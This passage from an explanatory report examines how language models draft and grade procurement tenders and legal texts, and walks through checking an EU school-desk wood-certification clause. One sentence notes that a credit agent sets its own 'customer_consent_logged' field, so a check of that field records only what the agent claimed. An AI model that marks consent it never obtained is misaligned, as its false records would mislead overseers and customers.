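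The second stage can detect only the violations that get through the first, so the whole process would find about two thirds of all violations (0.89 × 0.74 = 0.66) if the two stages fail independently. False alarms are the larger problem. The published figures imply that the model flags about 41% of the rules that an advertisement obeys. If an advertisement breaks 2 of the 50 rules, the reviewer would get about 21 flags, of which one or two would be real violations.

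When the software could not read an answer, the researchers also counted it as "no violation", which affected about 5% of the best model's answers. Sending those answers to a person would be an easy improvement. The models had only one to three billion parameters, so larger ones would probably do better.

### Rules that a program can settle

Staged review assumes that someone has sorted the rules into those a program can check and those that need judgment. A program can check "The deadline must be at least 40 days after publication" by counting the days, but "The criteria must be proportionate to the contract" needs judgment. Many rules need both. For example, if material conflicts of interest must be disclosed within three business days, a program can count the days, but deciding which conflicts are material takes judgment.

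*Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) tested whether language models can tell which conditions a machine can check and which depend on judgment. Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 labelled 832 conditions from sources including the EU AI Act, guidance from FINRA (which regulates American stockbrokers), and the rulebook of an AI agent that handles credit.

The models agreed almost perfectly on obvious cases, with kappas between 0.92 and 0.99, but kappa fell to between 0.20 and 0.50 on regulatory text. Llama labelled 37% of the judgment-dependent conditions as machine-checkable, while GPT-4o labelled 74% of the machine-checkable ones as judgment-dependent. On the credit agent's rules, however, GPT-4o labelled 71% of the judgment-dependent conditions as machine-checkable, more than any of the other three models. An official therefore can't simply pick the most cautious model, because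 a model that is cautious on one set of rules may not be on another.

Sending a judgment to a program is a worse mistake than sending a calculation to an expert, because the expert loses only a minute on the calculation, but no expert ever sees the judgment. For example, one rule prohibited the agent from setting the field "customer_consent_logged" to true without explicit consent. A program can look up the field's value, but the agent sets that value, so the lookup shows only what the agent claimed.

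The exact percentages are uncertain because a language model supplied the labels treated as correct for the regulatory text, and the credit agent's rulebook contained only 24 judgment-dependent conditions. Rhodes repeated the test on 53 FINRA rules that a person had labelled. The models again disagreed, but this time all four leaned towards caution.

His main concern is software that has to sort new rules while it is running. A procurement office has an easier task because its rules change slowly and a lawyer can sort them once for all later tenders.

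### Why a second model may repeat the mistake

Using a second model to check the first helps only as far as the two make different mistakes. Suppose two graders each miss one in five clauses that contain a wrong percentage. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same clause one time in 25. If they always miss the same clauses, the second grader catches nothing that the first missed, and one in five wrong clauses still gets through.

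A model that checks a draft is likely to share some errors with the model that wrote it, because language models learn from much of the same text. Magesh and colleagues note that a model may have seen far more text about a general rule than about its exception, and may follow its training even when the retrieved documents contain the exception. If most published furniture tenders ask for 70% certified wood, the drafting model is likely to write 70%, and the checking model is likely to accept it.

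Rhodes found that agreement among four models was less reliable when they all leaned the same way. On regulatory text, where the models leaned in opposite directions, 97% of the conditions that all four called machine-checkable really were. On the credit agent's rules, where all four leaned the same way, the figure was 83% (34 of 41). Rhodes tested the sorting of rules, so the results are only indirect evidence about grading tenders.

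Using a stronger grader does reduce errors. On AIReg-Bench, GPT-5 had a kappa of 0.849, far above o3 mini, and almost no tendency to rate too high or too low. There is less evidence that stronger models share the same blind spots. Rhodes added a model that reasons at length before it answers, and that model wrongly labelled 92% of the agent's judgment-dependent conditions as machine-checkable. But this was a small open model, and developers have since released far more capable ones. None of these studies tested whether the newest systems still make the same mistakes as each other.

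Choosing graders from different companies is sensible, but it doesn't guarantee that they will make different mistakes. Rhodes's four models came from three developers and still made the same mistakes on the agent's rules.

Stricter instructions have mixed effects. When Marino and colleagues told GPT-4o to be harsh and critical, its ratings became less lenient, but the other three measures of agreement with the experts got worse. Rhodes wrote longer instructions with a step-by-step procedure and eight worked examples. The models then disagreed much less about regulatory text, but the new consensus was right only 57.7% of the time, compared with 88.8% where the models had agreed without the longer instructions. Replacing the examples with eight others that were equally correct raised the accuracy of the new consensus to 75.9%. If an office's graders agree after such a change, the office should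 test them on clauses with known errors before trusting them.

Rhodes also tried using a model as the reference judge. He had software write a small program for each condition from the AI Act and accepted the condition as machine-checkable if the program always agreed with the judge on new cases. Of the 173 conditions, 43 passed this test, and 79.1% of those were in fact machine-checkable. But for 16 of the 43, the judge had given the same verdict in every case, so a program could agree by always giving that verdict. Two thirds of the other 27 were machine-checkable, only slightly more than the 62.2% among all conditions where the judge's verdict varied. Agreement with the judge showed that a program could reproduce the judge's answers, including the wrong ones.

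Another approach is to break the draft into single claims and check each one. This helps with the desk clause, because "does section 4 require 70% for school desks?" is a much more specific question than "is this a good clause?". But a model still has to answer it, and may misread section 4 in the same way as the model that wrote the clause. Like SwissSPC's row-by-row grading, the method also misses omissions, such as the clause's failure to mention equivalent proof. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* adds that FActScore, a well-known method of this type, treats Wikipedia as the truth and does not handle legal citations or the period in which a law applies.

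Software can at least make sure that each check has been carried out. Khosravi and Huo (2026) built PRIME, a program that fixes in advance which checks each conclusion requires, records the results and blocks any conclusion they don't justify. They tested it on 480 tasks from public records, such as reports of software vulnerabilities and drug recalls. A language model that could see the requirements still reported unjustified conclusions on 26.7% of the tasks without PRIME, and on none with it.

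That is a strong reason to enforce checks with a program instead of instructing a model to apply them. But as Khosravi and Huo stress, the program doesn't test whether the requirements or the recorded results are true. If someone wrongly enters 70% as the requirement for school desks, PRIME will still approve the clause and record its reasons.

### Exhaustive lookup

Software is better than people at looking up every source. A tender may contain hundreds of references, and a tired reviewer will open some and trust the rest. A program can look up all of them, compare every quotation with the original character by character and report any document that has a newer version. The first stage of the Capital One system has 680 emails and 460 rules, which makes 312,800 possible pairs, far more than a legal team could read.

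Lookup also catches invented citations, which are a common failure. Liu and colleagues found them in more than 1,000 court filings, and the number of such filings is growing each year. *Commit or Abstain?* cites a public tracker with 2,203 court matters that involve AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. A simple search would have exposed many of the invented sources before filing.

However, the search needs access to the sources. Liu and colleagues warn that AI systems and litigants without subscriptions to commercial legal databases are at a disadvantage. A town has the same problem if its own guidelines exist only as scattered PDF files. It would first have to collect them, along with the dates each was in force. After that, each search takes almost no effort, so the office can repeat it after every edit, including the last one before publication.

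## Errors that specialists find in drafts that pass

A draft may apply the wrong source even after software has looked up every source in it. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025), three language models took the exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears appeals in disputes over public tenders, and each wrote a judgment. The exam's official jury of specialists failed all three, while a model grader gave each at least 85 points out of 100.

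### The Polish examination

Candidates for the Chamber need a law degree, a further legal qualification, such as judge or attorney, and at least five years' experience in procurement and civil law. They answer 50 multiple-choice questions and then have two hours to write a judgment on a set of facts. To pass the written part, they must score at least 50 of 100 points on the judgment and make no "cardinal" errors in it. The models did not take the interview that follows. Poland's Public Procurement Office, which supports the Chamber, started the study to find out which tasks a language model could take on.

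The models were OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik 2.6, a much smaller Polish model. They could search earlier judgments, official summaries and a commentary on all 623 articles of the Public Procurement Law, whereas the human candidates relied on what they knew. The research team did not see the questions or the case in advance, kept to the official time limits and submitted each model's first result uncorrected.

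Software divided the writing into steps. It extracted formal facts such as dates and fees, then listed the allegations in the appeal with the provisions and facts behind each. The model drafted an outcome and reasons for each allegation, and the software assembled these into a judgment. Karp and colleagues expected that tying the reasons to the extracted provisions would reduce invented law.

According to the official answers, the case concerned a public buyer that had rejected a bid because one of the bidder's documents was incomplete. The bidder should win the appeal because Article 107(2) of the procurement law obliged the buyer to ask for the missing material. Article 107(3) prohibits some additions of this kind, but it didn't apply here because the faulty document contained nothing relevant to the criteria for evaluating the bids.

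On the multiple-choice test, GPT-4.1 answered 74% of the questions correctly and Bielik 70%. Claude ran out of time after 30 of the 50 questions and got 20 right. The jury had expected more than 90%, since a person with all the statutes at hand would have scored nearly 100%.

The written judgments did much worse with the jury. The table gives the jury's score first and the grader's second:

| Criterion (maximum points) | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 Sonnet | Bielik 2.6 |
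|---|---|---|---|
| Structure of the judgment (20) | 18 / 15 | 10 / 18 | 1 / 15 |
| Use of legal provisions (30) | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 |
| Analysis of the facts (30) | 5 / 27 | 8 / 27 | 4 / 25 |
| Logic or wording of the ruling (10) | 7 / 10 | 5 / 9 | 0 / 9 |
| Language and style (10) | 7 / 8 | 7 / 8 | 3 / 8 |
| Total (100) | 37 / 88 | 30 / 90 | 8 / 85 |

The fourth criterion appears as "logic flow" in the results but as the wording of the ruling in the grader's instructions, so its scores may measure different things.

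For GPT-4.1, legal provisions and factual analysis account for 50 of the 51 points between the grader's total and the jury's. The grader was not generous on every mark, since it scored the structure of GPT-4.1's judgment more strictly than the jury did. Its totals also failed to separate good work from bad. The best and worst are 5 points apart, compared with 29 for the jury, and the grader ranked Claude above GPT-4.1.

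### The errors behind the gap

All three models got the central legal question wrong. GPT-4.1 failed to distinguish the content of the bid from its supporting documents, and it based its reasoning on a problem that did not exist in the case. The earlier rulings it cited were irrelevant or misapplied. Claude misinterpreted Article 107(3) and cited articles that don't exist. Bielik mostly repeated provisions from the exam text without interpreting them, and it confused the ban on adding documents with the question of whether the bid met the requirements.

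Looking up the citations would have caught invented law, such as the "Article 514(4)" that the jury found, but not the misuse of Article 107(3), which is a real provision on incomplete documents and is next to the paragraph that decides the case. To spot that error, a reader has to know when a buyer must let a bidder complete a document and when the buyer is not allowed to.

A correct outcome can also hide bad reasoning. The jury considered Claude's ruling largely correct, but the reasons didn't support it. A reviewer who checked only who won the appeal would have approved the judgment.

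All three judgments allocated the costs incorrectly. Under the official answer, the buyer owes the bidder 18,760 zloty: 15,000 for the appeal fee, 3,600 for legal representation and 160 for travel. The bidder had paid a fee of 20,000, so getting the total right depends on knowing the correct fee. Bielik's cost order also contradicted its own reasons, and its judgment was dated before the appeal. The jury also objected to the number of panel members, but the paper is inconsistent about the correct number.

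The grader, GPT-4o, had the official answers in its prompt, along with an instruction to mark with the critical eye of a senior judge. Its feedback identified that Bielik had relied on Article 107(3) where Article 107(2) was needed, but called this a "minor discrepancy" and gave 28 of 30 points. Its feedback on Claude's judgment described the provisions as "correctly referenced", although some of them don't exist.

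This complicates the finding by Marino and colleagues that graders do well when they are given the rule. GPT-4o had both the rule and the answer, and in Bielik's case it found the error but didn't identify it as decisive. An office could instruct its grader to give no points for legal provisions if the deciding one is wrong. This might well help, but Karp and colleagues did not test it.

### Why the judgments looked sound

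At first glance, the judgments looked legally valid even to the jury. GPT-4.1's text was especially hard to tell from a professional document, and one juror remarked that "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully". Its high score for structure helps explain this, since readers first see the heading, the ruling and the familiar legal phrases, and GPT-4.1 got most of these right. These features are a reasonable sign of competence when a lawyer writes the judgment, because lawyers learn the form and the law together, but a language model can reproduce the form without applying the law correctly.

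Karp and colleagues overstate how well the models wrote when they describe the language as exceptionally good. The jury gave GPT-4.1 and Claude 7 out of 10 points each and Bielik only 3. Bielik's judgment was too terse for the jury to understand. The danger of a convincing but wrong text therefore comes mainly from the larger models, and it probably grows as models write better.

### Formal facts are much easier

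The models did far better at extracting formal facts. Karp and colleagues tested this on 101 cases, mostly from the Chamber's records, and one researcher checked the reference answers by hand. GPT-4.1 averaged an F1 score of 97.3% on seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the appellant had sent the buyer a copy of the appeal. It was right 98.1% of the time on dates, amounts and other values.

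F1 combines precision, the share of the model's "yes" answers that are correct, with recall, its detection rate for the real "yes" cases:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A program can have a high F1 score and still perform poorly on rare cases. Only 4% of the appeals in the data were late. A program that labeled every appeal "in time" would have 96% precision and 100% recall for that label, giving an F1 score of 98%. Yet it would miss every late appeal, so its recall for "late" would be zero.

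GPT-4.1's average covers seven questions, but not whether the appeal was late. The software calculates that from other values, including the period's start date, which GPT-4.1 got right in 97% of cases. About three start dates were therefore wrong, and about four appeals were late. The wrong dates might have affected most of the late appeals or none of them, so the published figures don't show how reliably the system finds late appeals.

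The good results are still plausible, because the answer to each question is usually in one place in the text. A program can then calculate the deadline, which in the exam case moved from Saturday 3 May to Monday 5 May. But the jury found that the judgment Claude drafted got the procedural deadlines wrong and named the wrong type of signature. A model that extracts facts reliably can still use them incorrectly when it writes.

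The software assumed that the appellant had met any formal requirement the text did not mention. That design choice would be risky outside an exam. Exam cases state the important facts clearly, but in a real file, a power of attorney that is not mentioned may be missing.

### Limits of the Polish experiment

Each model wrote one judgment on one case, and the paper doesn't report how the human candidates scored on it, so the difficulty of the case is hard to judge. The jury also knew the texts came from AI, because the law did not allow the team to disclose the exam questions early enough for a blind test. The jurors maintained that this made no difference because the texts were so much worse than the human ones. That may be true of the judgment Bielik wrote, but the claim is hard to reconcile with their first impression that the texts looked valid.

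Lawyers also disagree when they mark the same answer. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) cites a German study in which 23 graders marked 15 law exams from 0 to 18. The highest and lowest marks for an answer were 6.47 points apart on average, about a third of the scale. The Polish jury and the grader differed by 51 to 77 points out of 100, so ordinary disagreement between examiners is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

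The search system may have caused some of the errors. It looked for passages with similar wording, but these sometimes came from a different statute or dealt with different facts. Only one lawyer worked closely with the team, and the researchers think more legal advice would have prevented some mistakes. The experiment therefore tested one particular system built around 2025 models, and a different system might have done better with the same models.

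### Newer models and graders

Results from 2026 suggest that models have improved a good deal at this kind of task. Nagl and colleagues gave 12 models German exam cases that require a full written solution. The pass mark was half of the points, as in Poland. Of about 580 published cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 83%, GPT-5.4 passed 78% and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 76%. The models may have seen some of these cases in training, but these three each passed at least 93% of 15 cases written for the study.

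GPT-5.4-mini awarded these marks, which raises the same doubt as in Poland. Nagl and colleagues checked the grader against 45 solutions that lawyers or advanced law graders had each reviewed blind three times. Its marks correlated with the human marks at 0.76, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.60, which is much better than GPT-4o's performance in the Polish exam. However, only 15 of the 45 solutions were written by a model alone. The improvement is probably real, but the pass rates are less certain than the hundreds of cases suggest. A solution can also pass with 50 points despite containing an error that would make a tender fail.

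In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 the facts of 22 freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights and had it write a legal assessment of each. Three senior law students compared these assessments with the court's. The model went through the four steps of the court's analysis almost every time, and the students rated how fully it handled them at about 4 to 4.5 out of 5, depending on the prompt.

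Yet the researchers call the reasoning complete in structure but shallow in substance. The paragraphs of fact that the model cited matched those the court cited with an F1 score of only 0.51 to 0.53. The model predicted the outcome correctly in 77% to 82% of cases, but always answering "violation" would have been correct in 77%. A detailed prompt written by a legal expert improved the reasoning but not the predictions, so an office can't judge the reasoning by whether the outcome is correct.

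Three newer models graded the same assessments after being given the court's reasoning. They graded slightly more harshly than the students on how fully GPT-5.4 had handled each step, and did not repeat GPT-4o's extreme leniency. Their grades were consistent but agreed only weakly with the students' grades. Raina and colleagues conclude that a reliable grader can still be a poor substitute for a human one.

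*AppellateGen* (2026), a test of how well models write appeal judgments, reports closer agreement, with correlations of 0.45 to 0.77 between a model grader and four legal experts on 50 cases. These correlations measure how similarly the grader and the experts ranked the texts. A grader that scored every judgment 50 points higher than the experts did would rank them in the same order but still pass texts the experts would fail, so an office that uses a pass mark also has to compare the grader's actual scores with the experts'.

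Graders are most reliable when a question has a short official answer. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a model grader compared answers about regulations with the official ones and agreed with human raters 88.3% of the time. It accepted about 3% of the answers that the raters considered wrong. Most of its mistakes were rejections of answers that were correct but not specific enough. A full judgment has no single official answer, because the grader must also decide how much each fault matters.

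### Food-safety rules turned into software tests

A food-safety experiment produced much better ratings than the Polish exam. In *From Law to Gherkin*, Hassani, Sabetzadeh and Amyot (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B convert 30 provisions, mainly from Canadian regulations, into Gherkin, a format for describing what software should do. Each Gherkin scenario states a situation, an event and the required result. For example, given a dried egg product, when a laboratory analyses it, then it must contain no more than 5% water.

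The two models produced 60 specifications. Ten students at the University of Ottawa, from senior undergraduates to doctoral candidates, each assessed 12 of them, so that every specification had two reviewers. The students knew software testing but were not lawyers or food-safety specialists. They rated five qualities on five-point scales, and the top two grades made up the following shares of the 120 assessments:

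- Relevance to the legal provision: 95%
- Clarity: 100%
- Completeness: 94.2%
- One purpose per scenario: 93.4%
- Time saved, in the reviewer's own estimate: 91.7%

The ratings show that these models could produce useful first drafts from a legal text, with no reliable difference between Claude and Llama. But the completeness figure combines "fully complete" with "mostly complete", and only 75% of the assessments gave the top grade. In the other 30, the reviewer thought something was missing. A small omission that may be acceptable in an early software draft can lead to a breach when it occurs in a legal requirement.

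If the label on food made abroad names the responsible business in Canada, one provision usually requires the words "Imported by" and "importé par", or "Imported for" and "importé pour", before the name and address. The model's specification required the name and address but left out these words, so software built from it would approve an illegal label.

Under another provision, inspectors must determine the quantity of a packaged liquid as if it were at 20 °C. The model's specification instead required the liquid to be at 20 °C, and required the system to display a warning and refuse the measurement if it was not. Both reviewers objected to the warning, which is not in the regulation. One also pointed out that measuring the liquid at its existing temperature and calculating its volume at 20 °C is more practical.

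With a longer provision on animals, the model applied duties for horses to birds and left out several duties for birds, including one concerning the dates the birds recovered from disease.

In all, 25 comments described omitted requirements, clauses or variants, and 16 described irrelevant or invented content. Reviewers judged three specifications implausible, but both reviewers agreed on only one of them.

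The real number of omissions may be higher, because Hassani and colleagues had no correct specification to compare with. In their introductory example, the provision on whole egg sets limits for egg solids, water and bacteria, and also requires the egg to meet section B.22.034 of the Food and Drug Regulations. Both models copied the numerical limits correctly, but neither wrote a scenario that tests compliance with that section. The researchers use the example only to show how the models divided the rule into scenarios.

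The task partly explains why the ratings were so much higher than in the Polish study. The food-safety models received the right provision and had to restate it, and many of the provisions set measurable limits, whereas the Polish models had to decide which provision applied. The reviewers also differed, as the Polish jury consisted of experienced procurement adjudicators. Students might have rated the Polish judgments higher, and food lawyers might have been harsher on the specifications. Neither study can separate the effect of the task from that of the reviewer.

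### A classification of errors

The errors in these studies and in the SwissSPC evaluation fall into five types, each of which takes different knowledge to find:

| Type of error | Example | What the reviewer has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Misapplied provision | A Polish judgment relies on Article 107(3) instead of Article 107(2). | When the provision applies, its exceptions and the alternatives to it |
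| Omission | A food label rule lacks the words "Imported by". | Everything the law requires in this kind of text |
| Invented threshold | A SwissSPC table sets a figure that its guideline doesn't contain. | The exact text of the source and whether the buyer intended to go beyond it |
| Unenforceable wording | A tender asks for "transparent reporting" without saying what counts. | How bidders prove compliance and how officials measure it |
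| Internal contradiction | The order on costs doesn't follow from the reasons. | How the parts of the document depend on one another |

Invented sources are not on the list because a lookup usually finds them.

A clause can contain more than one type of error. The school desk clause, for example, misapplies the rule for office furniture and also omits the right to submit equivalent proof. If a reviewer corrected only the percentage, the published clause would still be defective.

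An internal contradiction is often the easiest error to find because the evidence is in the draft. Any careful reader can see that a judgment is dated before the appeal it decides. Other contradictions, such as an order on costs that is inconsistent with who won, take legal training to spot. Wording can be unenforceable even if it copies the source faithfully, because guidelines often state aims that a buyer still has to turn into something measurable. An experienced contract manager may notice more of these problems than a lawyer.

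Hassani and colleagues consider omissions the most dangerous errors because reviewers expect language models to invent things and so are more likely to notice inventions. Their reasoning is convincing for an invention as odd as refusing to measure a liquid that isn't at 20 °C, but less so for an invented threshold in a tender, which can look as plausible as the right one. In the Polish exam, the misapplied provisions did the most damage, leaving every model with zero out of 30 points on one criterion.

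Specialists may also agree that something is missing but disagree about how serious it is. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a Thai bar exam answer that reached an acceptable conclusion without naming section 1023/1, the deciding provision. One examiner gave it 1 point because of the omission. The other two gave it 7 and 8, one of them because the provision was implicit in the reasoning. Three model graders gave it between 5.5 and 6. A public body is safer treating such an omission as serious, because a losing bidder can challenge a decision that doesn't name its legal basis.

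## How an expert checks a draft

An expert has to compare an AI-drafted tender with the law, the buyer's policy and the market to find misapplied provisions or omissions. In the EU, the main standard for this comparison is *Directive 2014/24/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), which sets rules for technical specifications, award criteria and the proof buyers may demand.

Suppose that a city in an EU country wants to buy school desks, and a language model drafts this requirement:

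> All wood in the desks must be FSC or PEFC certified. Bidders must enclose a valid FSC or PEFC certificate with their offer. The city will exclude offers without one.

The draft's certification requirement is unlawful as written, because a buyer who asks for a label generally has to accept equivalent ones. This is true even though the wording is clear, the links to both certification schemes and the city's purchasing policy work, and the policy names the same two schemes.

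### Splitting the draft and tracing its sources

The reviewer first splits the draft into separate claims and duties and gives each a number. The three sentences about wood contain at least six:

1. The wood must come from a certified source.
2. This applies to all the wood in the desks.
3. Only FSC and PEFC certificates count.
4. The bidder must prove compliance with a certificate.
5. The certificate must arrive with the offer.
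6. The city will exclude a bidder who doesn't provide one.

Item 3 is easy to overlook because "FSC or PEFC certified" sounds like a description of the wood, but it also determines who can win the contract. Because it is a separate item, it needs its own justification.

The reviewer then opens the source of each item and finds the exact passage. The passage and the draft should agree on who has the duty, what it covers, any figures, and whether it is an obligation or a recommendation. The reviewer should also read the neighbouring paragraphs, because the provision that decided the Polish exam case was next to the one the models misapplied. If an item has no source, the buyer has to either deliberately adopt it or delete it.

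Source links make checking a draft quicker. In *Rethinking Knowledge Work*, Diener, Kaps and colleagues (2026) describe a language-model tool they built for a German data-centre company that bids for public contracts. The tool collects key information from tender documents into overviews and checklists, which staff verify using source links and their own knowledge. However, the links lead only to passages the tool used, so they don't help a reviewer find passages it left out.

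A draft can have working references and still have weak content. *AI-accelerated End-to-End Framework for Rapid Professional Upskilling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Ogburn, 2026) found no invalid cross-references among the 268 it checked in AI-drafted training materials, but only 5 of the 10 chapters met the target for how well the lessons built on each other.

### Legal basis, applicability and date

In the desk example, every item matches the city's policy, so an expert who only traced the items would approve the requirement. The expert next asks whether the policy is lawful and which other rules apply to this buyer, contract and date.

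As of January 2024, the directive covers local authorities' supply contracts worth at least 221,000 euros, excluding VAT. The European Commission revises the thresholds every two years, so the reviewer has to look up the current figure. Options and renewals count towards the contract's value. If the city plans to spend 200,000 euros on desks and wants an option to buy more for 60,000 euros, the contract's value is 260,000 euros. A reviewer who sees only the first figure would wrongly conclude that the contract is below the threshold.

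A directive mostly takes effect through national law, so the reviewer also needs the national statute. In Sweden, for example, the duty to accept equivalent labels is in chapter 9, section 14 of the Public Procurement Act. Contracts too small for the directive may still be subject to national rules, and a Swiss town has to follow Swiss law.

The date matters because the EU plans to replace the directive. On 9 September 2026, the Commission proposed a regulation that would apply directly in all member states. Quality would account for at least 30% of a bid's score, or 50% in labour-intensive contracts (Cyprus Mail, *EU proposes simpler public tender rules, ‘Buy European’ criteria*, 2026). Buyers could deviate from these minimums if they gave reasons, and the EU institutions aim to finish negotiations by the end of 2027 (National Law Review, *EU Public Procurement Act*). A draft written today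 that cites the 30% minimum as binding law would be wrong because the rule is not in force, even though the source exists and contains the figure.

### The rule on equivalent labels

The lawyer first has to find the right article. The directive defines a "label" as any document, certificate or attestation confirming that products or processes meet certain requirements. An FSC or PEFC certificate fits this definition, so Article 43 on labels applies. A buyer may require a specific label if it meets five conditions:

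- Its requirements concern only the subject of the contract and are suitable for describing the goods.
- Its criteria are objectively verifiable and don't discriminate.
- Its creators used an open procedure in which groups such as public bodies, consumers and manufacturers could take part.
- It is accessible to all interested parties.
- A third party sets its requirements, and the firm applying for the label has no decisive influence over that party.

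Even then, the buyer must accept every label that confirms equivalent requirements. If a bidder had no way to obtain the label or an equivalent in time, through no fault of its own, the buyer must also accept other suitable proof. A technical dossier from the manufacturer could suffice if it shows that the goods meet the requirements.

The draft breaks this rule by excluding every offer without an FSC or PEFC certificate. But Article 43 doesn't entitle every uncertified firm to submit its own evidence instead. A joinery that could have got a certificate in time but never applied would have a much weaker case than one whose certifier had no appointments before the deadline.

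When a buyer refers to a technical standard or, in exceptional cases, a brand, Article 42 requires the buyer to add the words "or equivalent". Article 44 covers test reports and certificates from conformity assessment bodies, the organizations that test and certify products. If a buyer names one such body, it must also accept certificates from equivalent bodies.

Article 43 does not explicitly require the words "or equivalent". The city could therefore argue that its requirement is lawful as long as officials accept equivalent labels in practice. This defence is weak here because the draft threatens to exclude offers with equivalent labels. The requirement might also deter a firm with an equivalent label from bidding, and officials would then have no chance to accept its label.

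A dispute about coffee machines shows the risk of correcting such wording later. In 2008, the Dutch province of North Holland invited bids to supply machines and ingredients. The coffee and tea had to carry the EKO label for organic products and the Max Havelaar label for fair trade, and bidders could earn points if other ingredients carried these labels too. The province later said it would accept other labels if their criteria were "equivalent or identical", according to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union.

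The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *European Commission v Kingdom of the Netherlands* (2012), case C-368/10, that accepting equivalents did not make up for the province's failure to list the criteria behind the labels. Bidders should be able to find the requirements in one official document from the buyer, without having to search for them or worry that the label's criteria have changed.

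The Court did not object to organic or fair-trade criteria as such. It rejected the Commission's argument that the points for labelled ingredients had too little to do with the contract. But the province erred by awarding those points without listing the criteria behind the labels or allowing other proof.

A reviewer also has to check the date of this judgment. The Court applied a 2004 directive that let buyers use the detailed specifications behind an environmental label but not require the label itself. The current directive allows buyers to require labels under the five conditions. A draft that cites C-368/10 for a general ban on requiring labels therefore cites a real judgment for an outdated rule. The duty to write clear requirements still applies because it follows from the principles of transparency and equal treatment.

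### Can a bidder prove it and an official measure it?

The Court of Justice of the European Union also set out a useful test in the coffee case. All reasonably informed bidders who take ordinary care must be able to understand a condition in the same way, and the buyer must be able to tell whether a bid meets it.

The province of North Holland failed this test when it required bidders to comply with criteria of "sustainability of purchases and socially responsible business". The Netherlands argued that informed firms understood these terms and could find plenty of information online. The Court disagreed, partly because the province asked bidders to explain how they met the criteria without specifying what information to provide. The "transparent reporting" criterion in the SwissSPC furniture catalogue has the same problem.

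A reviewer can test a requirement before publication. The technical specialist writes two short sample answers, one from a firm that complies and one from a firm that narrowly fails. The official who will evaluate the bids then marks both without knowing which is which. If the official can't tell them apart, or needs a document that the tender doesn't ask for, the requirement needs rewriting.

For the school desks, this trial would raise at least two questions: whether "all wood" includes chipboard and veneer, and what the certificate proves. A furniture maker's certificate normally shows that the firm has a system for handling certified wood, not that a particular desk contains any. The city therefore also needs delivery documents that identify the wood.

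Bidders notice unclear requirements too. Staff at the German company told Diener and colleagues that they often had to ask buyers for clarification. Small details matter to bidders because a single missing certificate can disqualify a bid.

Equivalence is particularly hard to measure. ModUpp2030, a Swedish procurement initiative, notes that neither the directive nor Swedish law explains how a buyer should assess whether another label is equivalent. The tender should therefore list the requirements that matter, so officials and bidders can compare labels against the same list. This also follows the Court's advice to put the requirements in one document.

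### The corrected requirement

The city could replace its draft with this wording:

> All wood and wood-based materials in the desks must come from forests that meet the requirements in Annex B. Bidders may prove this with an FSC certificate, a PEFC certificate or any other label that confirms equivalent requirements. If a bidder could not obtain such a label before the deadline for reasons beyond its control, the city will accept other suitable proof that the wood meets the requirements in Annex B, such as a technical dossier from the manufacturer. The supplier must provide delivery documents that identify the wood used in the desks.

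If certificates from both schemes are to count as proof, the technical specialist should include in Annex B only requirements that both schemes cover. Otherwise, some certified bidders would qualify without proving that they meet the extra requirements. The specialist also needs to read the schemes' full standards, because a label may contain requirements unrelated to the desks. In that case, the city can't demand the label itself, but Article 43 lets it use the relevant parts of the label's specifications.

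The buyer could also let any bidder submit individual evidence, as the German FSC guide does. This would help small joineries that have good evidence but no certificate, and avoid disputes about who is at fault for a missing certificate. But officials would have more files to assess, and those files would be harder to compare. Either version can work, but a lawyer should check the final wording against national law.

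### Searching for omissions

A comparison of two sets explains why a line-by-line check misses omissions. Let S be the set of requirements that the sources impose on a tender, and D the set of requirements in the draft:

unsupported requirements = D without S

omitted requirements = S without D

Suppose the sources impose 10 requirements and the draft contains 9, of which 8 come from the sources and 1 is invented. Checking each of the 9 against the sources will expose the invented one but not the 2 that were omitted. To find those, the reviewer has to start from the sources and check that each requirement appears in the draft.

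A reviewer does best to list the requirements before reading the draft, because a well-organized draft can influence their idea of what a complete tender contains. Nguyen and colleagues used a similar method for their training materials, drawing up a plan of the subject from authoritative sources and finding gaps by comparing the content with the plan instead of inspecting the text. In the furniture comparison, Gao and colleagues could count 8 missing criteria only because they had an expert's catalogue.

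For the school desks, a list based on the European Union's directive would include accessibility. Article 42 requires buyers to take account of people with disabilities, or of design for all users, when they write specifications for goods that people will use, unless they can properly justify an exception. Without the list, a reviewer could miss this, because a draft about certified wood, drawer sizes and delivery contains no reminder of pupils who use wheelchairs. The list would also include two rules on how the city organizes the purchase. The city has to announce in advance if it wants to allow alternative solutions, called variants, and it has to give its main reasons in the tender documents or a separate report if it doesn't divide the contract into lots.

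A reviewer who stops at the first source will have an incomplete list of duties. In the Canadian rules that Hassani and colleagues used, the general food regulations leave product-specific duties to a separate document, and some provisions in that document refer to a third set of regulations. The reviewer has to follow these references until they lead to no further duties.

The law may not list every technical or practical requirement that a draft omits. The city can look for missing requirements in its earlier tenders, bidders' questions about those tenders, and schools' complaints about the last desks. Under Article 40, it can also seek advice from independent experts or suppliers before it starts the procedure. If a supplier that advised the city later submits a bid, the city has to share the relevant information with the other bidders and give them enough time to prepare their offers.

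A language model can suggest further points once the reviewer has made an independent list. *Generative AI in Infrastructure Tendering* (Van Duuren, 2025), a TU Delft master's thesis, tested GPT-4o on reviewing anonymized Dutch tender documents. It compared the model's output with human texts and judgments, and adjusted the prompts to reduce invented content and encourage deliberation. In interviews and workshops, tender experts confirmed that such tools are relevant in practice but identified areas where human oversight remains essential. This supports using a model to raise questions during a review, though expert opinion does not measure how many omissions the model would find.

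The law may require some of the items missing from a draft and only permit others, so not every gap is an error. The lawyer should mark which items are mandatory so that the buyer can decide about the rest.

### Comparing the tender documents

The reviewer next compares the tender documents with one another. Under the directive, these include the contract notice, the technical specifications, the proposed contract terms, the forms for bidders and any additional documents. A language model may have written them in separate sessions, or an officer may have combined new text with an old template.

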